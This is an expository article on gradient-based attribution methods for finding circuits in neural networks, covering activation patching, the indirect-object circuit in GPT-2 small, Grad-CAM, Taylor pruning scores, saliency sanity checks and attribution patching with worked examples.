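# Gradient-based attribution scores for finding circuits in neural networks

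## Circuits, components and activation patching

Gradient-based attribution scores estimate how much each internal part of a neural network contributes to one of the network's outputs. Researchers use them mainly in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a trained network carries out and to describe them in terms a person can follow. Much of that work consists of looking for circuits, which are small sets of parts and connections that produce one particular behaviour. A researcher can look for a circuit by changing the parts one at a time and measuring what happens to the output, which is slow but gives a causal answer. She can also compute a gradient, which gives an estimate for every part at once, but these estimates are sometimes badly wrong. The literature on gradient scores is largely about how far they can replace the slower experiments.

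### Components and the residual stream

Most of the networks studied are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds to it, so the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, a rescaling step and a final matrix turn this sum into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary.

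An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point, converts the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a non-linear function and adds the result back. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used heavily in circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

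A component is any part that one can score or intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in the activations that seems to stand for one concept). A component's activation consists of the numbers it outputs on a given prompt. An edge connects two components when the earlier one's output enters the later one's input. Since all components add to the same sum, nearly every component has an edge to every component in later layers. In their survey of the field, *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$ of nodes and edges and a circuit as a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$ with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$. Their nodes are neurons, but work on language models more often uses whole heads and MLP layers as nodes.

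### The running example: indirect object identification

Later papers keep returning to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small does indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

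Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour backwards from the logits and found 26 heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 3.0, and less cleanly 0.10 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
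| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9, and less cleanly 5.8, 5.9 | Produce the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
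| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over part of the work if the name movers are missing |

Together, the heads find the names, discount the repeated one and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running and explained only the attention heads, although the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed.

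### Patching an activation

How does one show that head 9.9 matters? The usual method is activation patching, which also appears in the literature as causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. It needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour; the corrupted prompt resembles it closely but does not. For IOI a convenient corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary now does the giving and the right answer becomes "John". The procedure is then:

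1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the activations, and read the metric, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and read the same metric, which should now be negative.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches head 9.9, replace its activation with the stored clean one. Let all later layers recompute from there.
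4. Read the metric a third time and compare.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a scale:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $LD$ is the logit difference. With invented numbers, if the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0, the head has restored half of the behaviour and scores 0.5. Negative values are possible, and negative name movers produce them.

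Patching can also go the other way, by inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call restoring "denoising" and inserting "noising", and they warn that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a late head needs signals from both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but inserting a corrupted A breaks the behaviour. If either signal is enough, restoring A works, and corrupting A has no visible effect because B's signal is intact. Restoring therefore tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting tests whether it is necessary.

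Inserting is the version that the best-known gradient methods set out to estimate. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the effect of component $n$ is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter forces on the component. Patching just a few components can reverse a model's answer. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from sentences with the giver and receiver swapped, and inserted them into the original sentences. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16.

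Activation patching measures a component's total effect, since everything downstream recomputes and may pass the change along. A direct effect leaves out the routes through other components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate it. They changed one head, froze all the other heads at their original values, and let the change reach the logits only through the residual stream and the MLPs. A handful of heads in the last layers, including the name movers, stand out by that measure. The S-inhibition heads act earlier, by altering the name movers' queries, so looking at direct effects alone would miss most of their importance. A component's direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs and partly cancel.

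### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Wang and colleagues used averages, taken over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. To test a whole circuit, one ablates everything outside it and checks whether the rest still does the job. The degree to which it does is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

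$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

with $m$ the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on the metric, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty one.

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness more simply, as the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's. Their 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller set without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness cannot show that a circuit is complete. Redundancy is part of the reason. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. An experimenter who relied on that ablation alone would conclude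 that the name movers, which normally write the answer, hardly matter.

### Why patching is the reference, and what it depends on

Patching became the standard measure because it is an experiment. A head may be highly active on IOI sentences for reasons unrelated to the answer, so observing its activation can't establish whether it affects the answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into observation and intervention, and they count inspecting gradients as observation. Mueller and colleagues note that patching inserts values the component really takes on some input, so it is less likely than cruder interventions to push the network into a state it never otherwise enters. The choice of prompts also gives some control over what is being tested. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre finds the parts that handle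 the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the prompt finds where the model represents the language.

Because of the same flexibility, a patching score measures the importance of a component such as head 9.9 only for a particular prompt pair and metric. Zhang and Nanda showed this on the IOI circuit, counting a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", patching by logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones, almost every variant of the method detected all three. Both results are valid, because the two corruptions remove different information and patching measures the effect of whatever differs between the prompts. With either corruption, a head that raises the logits of all names equally does not affect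 a metric based on the difference between two names, which is an advantage when looking for heads that choose between names.

The metric can also hide a component's effect. Zhang and Nanda missed the negative name mover 11.10 when they measured the probability of the right name. That probability was already down to 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so a head that lowers it could barely change it. They recommend the logit difference instead. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but they warn that the corrupted run favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will raise the logit difference and look like a partial restoration. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

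A gradient score that disagrees with one patching experiment may agree with another. Comparing gradient scores with patching results only makes sense when both use the same prompts and metric.

### The cost, and the gradient

Each patched component needs its own forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and one prompt pair, that means 144 patched runs on top of the two ordinary ones. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, which brings the patched runs to 72,000. This is manageable for such a small model, but GPT-2 small also has more than 30,000 neurons, and patching each of them over 500 pairs would take more than 15 million runs. There are also many edges to patch. Counting only connections from a head to a head in a later layer, there are 66 pairs of layers with 144 connections each, or 9,504 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution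 Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, left patching of every edge out of their GPT-2 small comparisons because it required too much compute. Larger models have far more components. Kramár and colleagues treat a neuron at each token position as a separate component, and on a prompt of 1,024 tokens they count 2.7 billion of them in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

A gradient avoids the multiplication. It is a list of slopes, one for each number of interest inside the network. Each slope is how much the metric changes per unit of change in that number, when the number is raised very slightly. Calculus gives the slopes without anyone having to change the numbers, because every step of the network is a known mathematical function.

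One backward pass, the procedure also used in training, computes the gradients for all components. It starts at the metric, a single number, and computes the metric's slope with respect to the last layer's outputs. It then uses those slopes and the last layer's arithmetic to compute the slopes for the layer before, and so on back to the input. Suppose raising a late neuron by one unit raises the logit difference by 2, and raising an early head's output by one unit raises the neuron by 3. Along that route, the head's slope is 2 × 3 = 6. If the head reaches the output by several routes, their slopes add up. The pass reuses the neuron's slope when it computes the head's, so a network with ten thousand more components still needs only one pass. Because an ordinary gradient sums over all routes, it corresponds to a total effect, not a direct one.

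Multiplying each slope by the change that a patch would make estimates the patch's effect. The slope describes the effect of small changes, but a patch moves an activation all the way to its value on the other prompt, so the estimate is reliable only if the metric changes almost linearly between the two values.

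## Grad-CAM and the product of activation and gradient

The effect of a patch on the metric can be estimated by multiplying the change in an activation by the metric's gradient with respect to that activation. The simplest patch removes the activation by setting it to zero. The change is then minus the activation, so the estimated drop in the metric is the activation multiplied by its gradient. Many people outside circuit research have seen a version of this product in Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which shows which parts of an image contribute to a classifier's answer. Papers on circuits seldom mention Grad-CAM, and the similar arithmetic does not show that either method came from the other. Grad-CAM's formula also differs from the removal estimate in two ways that matter when scoring components.

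### From a class score to a heatmap

A convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers before transformers, slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, also called a feature map: a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier that many of these experiments use, each map is a 14 × 14 grid. Further layers combine the maps into one raw score per class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turned the maps into a heatmap for a chosen class $c$, such as "tiger cat", in four steps:

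1. Run the image through the network and take the raw class score $y^c$, before the network converts scores into probabilities.
2. Run a backward pass to the last convolutional layer. This gives the slope $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel $k$ at every position $(i,j)$, where $A^k$ is the channel's map.
3. Average the slopes over the $Z$ positions, so that each channel gets one weight:

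$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the maps, and replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse grid, which one stretches to the size of the image and lays over it. Besides the class score, Selvaraju and colleagues also started from the probability of an image caption and from a model's answer to a question about a picture, and a logit difference would work just as well.

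Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to features such as object parts and preserve their locations. Heatmaps from earlier layers located objects less well. Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of the heatmap because negative values tend to fall on objects of other classes. On an ImageNet test that requires the right class and a box around the object, keeping the negative values raised the error from about 60% to 75%. Using the largest gradient instead of the average, or taking absolute values of the gradients, changed the error by less than two points.

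To test whether Grad-CAM heatmaps match the effect of changing the image, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time and recorded how far the class score fell. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and these occlusion maps averaged 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than existing methods. But 0.254 is still weak agreement, so the effect of covering a particular patch is better measured directly.

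### From a heatmap to a score for a component

A heatmap ranks positions, whereas a search for circuits has to rank components. The same ingredients give a score for a channel if one adds over positions and keeps the channels apart:

$$s_k = \alpha_k^c \sum_{i}\sum_{j} A^k_{ij}$$

Summing $s_k$ over all channels gives the same total as summing the heatmap over all positions before step 4 removes its negative values. Grad-CAM divides this total among positions, while $s_k$ divides it among channels.

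To see how this relates to removal, let a component's activation consist of the numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and let $m$ be the metric. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at the current activation in a straight line, predicts the metric when all these numbers are zero:

$$m(0) \approx m(a) - \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} \quad\text{so}\quad m(a) - m(0) \approx \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

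The sum on the right is activation × gradient. It estimates how much the metric would fall if the component's output were set to zero (zero ablation), so a negative value means the metric is expected to rise. For head 9.9 in the indirect-object circuit, the score is the sum of each number in the head's output multiplied by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that number. The estimate can be badly wrong if the metric has levelled off (saturation), because the slope is then close to zero even though removing the component might change the metric a great deal.

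Grad-CAM averages a channel's gradients over positions before multiplying by the activations, while the removal estimate multiplies at each position and then adds the results. Suppose a channel has two positions, with activations (2, 0) and gradients (3, −1). The average gradient is 1 and the activations add up to 2, so $s_k = 1 \times 2 = 2$. Multiplying position by position gives $2 \times 3 + 0 \times (-1) = 6$. If the network's output score is linear in these two activations, setting the channel to zero lowers that score by exactly 6. The second position contributes nothing to this change because its activation is already zero, but its negative gradient lowers the average that Grad-CAM applies to the first position. This can give $s_k$ the wrong sign. With the same activations and gradients of (1, −3), $s_k$ is −2, while the removal estimate is +2.

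With $g_i$ for the gradient at position $i$ and bars for averages over the $Z$ positions, the two scores are related by

$$\sum_i a_i g_i = Z\,\bar a\,\bar g + Z\,\text{cov}(a, g)$$

The first term on the right is $s_k$. The second contains the covariance, which is positive when the gradient tends to be high where the activation is high. In the first example the terms are 2 and 4. The scores agree when the covariance is zero, for example when the gradient is the same at every position. This is true of the networks for which Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, was designed, which average each final map into one number, $F^k$, and compute the class score as a weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k^c F^k$. Every position in a map then has the gradient $w_k^c / Z$, so averaging the gradients doesn't change them, and the product gives $w_k^c F^k$, which is the channel's contribution to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues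 proved that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM in this case, up to a constant factor. In networks with more layers after the maps, the gradient can vary between positions, so the scores may differ.

The other difference is that Grad-CAM drops negative values, which makes a cleaner heatmap for a class such as "cat". A component score has to keep them, because a head that lowers the logit of the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, should get a negative score.

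### Pruning channels and heads

Engineers who wanted smaller networks arrived at the position-by-position product by a different route. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it cheaper to run, and one would like to delete the parts that matter least. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, started from the brute-force approach: remove each feature map in turn and record the change in the loss, the error measure that training minimises. They called this the oracle. VGG-16 has 4,224 feature maps, so each round of the oracle takes thousands of evaluations. They replaced it with a Taylor estimate,

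$$\Theta(z^{(k)}) = \Big|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial C}{\partial z^{(k)}_m}\, z^{(k)}_m\Big|$$

where $C$ is the loss, $z^{(k)}$ is a feature map and $M$ is the number of positions in it. Apart from the division by $M$, this is the size of the removal estimate. They computed it separately for each training example and averaged the results.

An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), dropped this first-order term on the grounds that training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that the term still varies between examples, and that its average absolute value reflects how much it varies. The score therefore measures how strongly removing a channel would change the loss on individual examples, whether up or down. This is useful for pruning but less useful for explaining a behaviour, because a channel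 that helps and one that hinders can get the same score.

Molchanov and colleagues compared their Taylor score with the oracle on several networks by rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering. The table shows the results. "Rescaled" means they divided each layer's scores by the layer's overall magnitude.

| Network and task | Within layers | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
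| AlexNet, 102 flower species | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| AlexNet, 200 bird species | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16, 200 bird species | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, 102 flower species | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

Within a layer, the product predicts the effect of removing a map fairly well, though on the bird task the correlation fell from 0.95 in VGG-16's first layer to 0.54 in the eighth. Across layers, the raw product is close to useless for VGG-16 because it ranks maps in the first layers too high. This is a concern for circuit searches that sort raw scores into a single list, since they have to compare heads in different layers. Rescaling the scores fixed most of the problem here. A map's average activation, which uses no gradient, reached a correlation of 0.56 within layers on the VGG-16 bird task, so a fair amount of the agreement may come simply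 from strongly active maps being important.

The pruned networks are weaker evidence about the score. Molchanov and colleagues cut the computation of a hand-gesture recogniser by a factor of 12.6 and lost 2.5% in accuracy. But they trained the network further between removals and again at the end, so the remaining maps could have compensated for the removed ones. On ImageNet, among networks that needed the same amount of computation, those with maps removed at random did at most 4% worse than those with maps removed by score.

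Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought the same score to attention heads. They multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and asked how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \Big|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\Big| = \mathbb{E}_x \Big|\text{Att}_h(x)^T \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \text{Att}_h(x)}\Big|$$

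Here $\text{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the data. The second form follows from the chain rule, because raising the mask scales up the head's whole output. Switching the head off changes the mask by one unit, so the slope is also a first-order estimate of the effect. Michel and colleagues noted that their score is equivalent to the Taylor criterion of Molchanov and colleagues and, like them, rescaled the scores by layer.

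They tested an English-to-French translation transformer and BERT, a Google language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. First they removed heads one at a time. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and four of those improved it. Then they removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with those with the lowest $I_h$. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable effect, but performance fell sharply beyond that.

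Michel and colleagues also tried deleting heads in the order given by the one-at-a-time removals, but the order given by the gradient score $I_h$ worked better. This is surprising because $I_h$ only estimates the effect of removal. One likely reason is that the one-at-a-time ranking used the net change in translation quality or accuracy over a whole test set, where gains and losses cancel, while $I_h$ adds up absolute effects on single examples. Another is that when only one head is removed, the heads that can substitute for it remain, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of removing forty heads together. The comparison shows that $I_h$ gives a good order for deleting heads, but not how closely it matches the effect of removing any particular head.

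*Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) later found a similar pattern. Ranking heads by attribution scores worked about as well for pruning as the Taylor ranking, and much better than ranking them by measured accuracy changes. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) used Michel and colleagues' score to find and remove the most important heads for each task, instead of the least important ones. This is close to a circuit question, since the aim is to learn which heads a task depends on. Comparing scores across layers is still a problem. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) reports that pruning by the head score in a 12-layer transformer removes mostly heads in the lower layers. This is the reverse of the bias in the raw scores for VGG-16, so there seems to be no single correction that works for every network.

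### Randomisation tests

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are a type of saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that matter for a prediction. By 2018 there were many methods for making saliency maps, but researchers had few ways to judge their quality beyond looking at them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any explanation of a trained model should pass.

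The first test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on the weights. The second test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new model until it has memorised them. This model's maps should differ from those of a model trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues applied both tests to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

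Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by Grad-CAM's, failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network the experimenters randomised. However, on one similarity measure, which compares the structure of two images, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar as those of the two failing methods, perhaps because coarse, smooth maps tend to look alike.

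The product of input and gradient, the case closest to component scores, gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the product's map. Rank correlations of the absolute values stayed high, but with the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues traced the visible structure to the input. When they held an image fixed and multiplied it by random vectors in place of gradients, the structure of the image still dominated the product. The same could happen inside a network. A component whose activation is zero always scores zero, and one with a large output will tend to get a large absolute score even when the gradient is noise. So a ranking of heads by absolute score may partly reflect the size of their outputs. One can check this by recomputing the scores with random gradients.

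Others have since questioned how much the tests can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result of the weight test depends on the task. On specially built images containing several objects, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. The results of *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) were closer to the original finding, since every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. Researchers still use the weight test on new image models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

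There is little evidence that these failures pushed researchers away from gradients and towards interventions. Adebayo and colleagues tested maps over pixels and did not discuss interventions on components, and the two methods nearest to later circuit scores, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed. At most, the paper gave people a reason to distrust visually appealing maps. The case for patching is that it is an experiment, which is true whether or not gradient methods pass these tests. Passing the tests also wouldn't make a score a substitute for patching, because a score can depend on every weight in the network and still wrongly predict the effect of removing a component.

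### Many computations under one name

The formula for Grad-CAM assumes a grid of positions and a set of channels, which vision transformers do not supply in the same form. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, and most add a classification token that the last layer uses to predict the class. To apply Grad-CAM, one has to decide what to use in place of the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang et al., 2026) lists six candidates in every layer, including the attention weights, the outputs of single heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. One must then choose between the gradient at the classification token and the average over the patches and, where heads are involved, decide whether to sum them before or after removing negative values.

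Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for one image and one standard model, ViT-B/16, when the choice of layer is included. They computed many of them for a photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlight the dog, some highlight the surroundings, and some look almost inverted. In the last layer, the maps that use the average gradient over patches are nearly blank because only the classification token goes on to the classifier, which makes the gradient at every patch zero. The pictures do not show which version is most faithful, and Wall and colleagues do not claim that they do. They object that a reader who learns only that someone "used Grad-CAM" can't tell which computation produced the heatmap.

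Such gaps are common. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched for papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found 175. Only 26 justified their version or named an earlier adaptation they had followed, and these 26 used 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. The search covered two sets of conference proceedings and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. In 135 papers the heatmap was only an illustration, but 23 built it into a larger method, where using a different version of Grad-CAM could change the results as well as the heatmap.

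The treatment of signs can change what a map shows. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, multiplied attention weights by their gradients in three ways, using only the positive gradients, all gradients with their signs, or the gradients' absolute values. The absolute version highlighted the objects in an image but did not distinguish between classes. The signed version worked well on images with two kinds of animal, giving positive values to the target animal and negative values to the other, but it worked poorly on images with only one kind. These judgements are based on a handful of example images. Only the signed product can still be read as an estimate of the effect of removing an attention weight, and only within a single layer, because the method then multiplies the results of successive layers together.

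A total score for a head requires fewer of these choices. It needs no grid, and it is the same whether computed before or after the linear map that writes the head's output into the residual stream, because the chain rule moves the matrix from the activation to the gradient without changing the product. Researchers still have to choose the metric, how to treat signs, any rescaling by layer, and the value to compare the activation with. The plain product compares the activation with zero, and some recent circuit work still uses it without a contrasting prompt.

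## Attribution patching: estimating an intervention from one gradient

Activation × gradient estimates the effect of setting a component's output to zero. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts estimates the effect of activation patching instead. Nanda introduced the method under that name in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project he had worked on at Anthropic in February and March 2022. He knew of other gradient methods for scoring inputs and internal activations, but of none that aimed to approximate patching. Kramár and colleagues credit the idea of using a Taylor expansion both to Nanda and to earlier pruning work such as that of Molchanov and colleagues.

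### Deriving the estimate

Take one component. Let $a$ be its activation on the prompt the model is processing, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt, and $m(a)$ the metric as a function of this one activation, with the prompt fixed and all later layers recomputed. Patching measures $m(a') - m(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx \sum_i (a'_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

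with the slopes taken at $a$. If $a'$ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $-\sum_i a_i\, \partial m/\partial a_i$. That is activation × gradient with a minus sign, because it estimates the change in the metric and not the drop.

When the baseline is a component's output on a second prompt instead of zero, a component with the same output on both prompts scores exactly zero, however large that output is. If two indirect-object sentences differ only in the second mention of a name, every component scores zero at the positions before that mention, because no position can attend to later ones. Components that lead the model to predict a name also score low if they respond equally to both sentences.

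Activation × gradient has no such control. Nanda tried a version of it on attention weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient on the clean prompt alone. This quickly identified several of the important heads in the indirect-object circuit, but he suspected that it also picked up connections that only help the model predict that a name should come next.

The procedure for attribution patching is:

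1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
3. Choose the run that the patch would alter, do a backward pass from its metric, and store the slope for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract its activation in that run from its activation in the other run, multiply the differences by the slopes, and add up the products.

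Nanda estimated how much compute attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as four forward passes, or some 30,000 times less. He admitted that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. But even that first stage takes 1,200 forward passes, about 300 times as much compute as attribution patching.

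### A worked example

Suppose the metric depends on two neurons in the same layer:

$$m = 2a_1 - 0.5a_2^2$$

On the prompt being run, the activations are (1, 0.5), so the metric is 2 − 0.125 = 1.875. On the other prompt, they are (0.2, 1.5). Patching both neurons with these values makes the metric 0.4 − 1.125 = −0.725, a change of −2.6.

The estimate uses the slopes at the starting point. The slope for $a_1$ is 2 everywhere, and the slope for $a_2$ is $-a_2$, which is −0.5 at that point.

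| | Change in activation | Slope at the start | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ alone | −0.8 | 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| $a_2$ alone | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both | | | −2.1 | −2.6 |

The estimate for $a_1$ is exact because the metric is linear in $a_1$. The estimate for $a_2$ is only half the true effect because it uses a slope of −0.5 over the whole range, while the metric's actual slope steepens from −0.5 to −1.5 as $a_2$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

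The missing −0.5 is the next term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activations and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as the activations change. In the example the only non-zero entry of $H$ is −1, for $a_2$. The term is therefore ½ × (−1) × 1² = −0.5, and the remainder is zero because the metric contains no power higher than a square.

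Here the true effects of the two separate patches add up to the joint effect. If the metric also contained the product $a_1 a_2$, the joint change would differ from the sum of the separate changes by −0.8 × 1.0 = −0.8, and patching one neuron at a time would not reveal this interaction either. Zhang and Wang point out that such terms affect predictions for whole circuits but not the ranking of single components, since that ranking is based on separate patches.

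### Which prompt supplies the gradient

Nanda took the gradient on the corrupted prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation. Syed et al. and Kramár et al. took it on the clean prompt, which estimates the effect of inserting a corrupted activation. Both methods require the same amount of compute, but their scores can differ in magnitude as well as sign.

In the worked example, going back from (0.2, 1.5) to (1, 0.5) raises the metric by 2.6. The slopes at the new starting point are 2 and −1.5, so the estimate is 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.1. This overstates the change by 0.5, whereas the estimate in the forward direction understated it by 0.5. Slopes taken halfway, at (0.6, 1.0), are 2 and −1, which give exactly 2.6. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a midpoint gradient of this kind to analyze patches to parts of the residual stream. Computing one for every component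 in a network would require a separate run of the model for each, with that component set halfway between its two values, which would lose the efficiency of attribution patching.

In a real network, the two gradients also differ because all the other activations differ between the runs. In the earlier example where two signals are both needed, the metric is $AB$, and both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The slope for $A$ is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one, which correctly predicts the effects of restoring $A$ alone in the corrupted run and corrupting $A$ alone in the clean run.

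If either signal is enough, as with the metric $A + B - AB$, the two slopes swap, and each again matches the patch made in that run. So the estimate, like patching itself, differs between restoring and inserting. Anyone who checks scores by patching has to patch in the matching direction, or correct scores will look wrong.

The estimate may also be less accurate for restoring than for inserting. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching, on indirect-object sentences in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter open language model. Its ranking agreed notably less well with the effects of restoring than with those of inserting. They had no satisfactory explanation and called the evidence preliminary.

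### Adding up the scores

A head's output is a list of numbers at every token position, so step 4 of the procedure produces one product per number per position. Adding all the products gives the head's score for the prompt pair. Adding them separately at each position shows where in the sentence the head matters. The scores of all the heads in a layer add up to the score of the layer's attention output. The effects of real patches may not add up this way, because the heads can interact.

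Scores from different layers should not be added, because the sum can count the same influence twice. The gradient for a head in layer 7 already includes that head's influence through a head in layer 8, and the layer-8 head's own change between the prompts may partly result from the change in layer 7.

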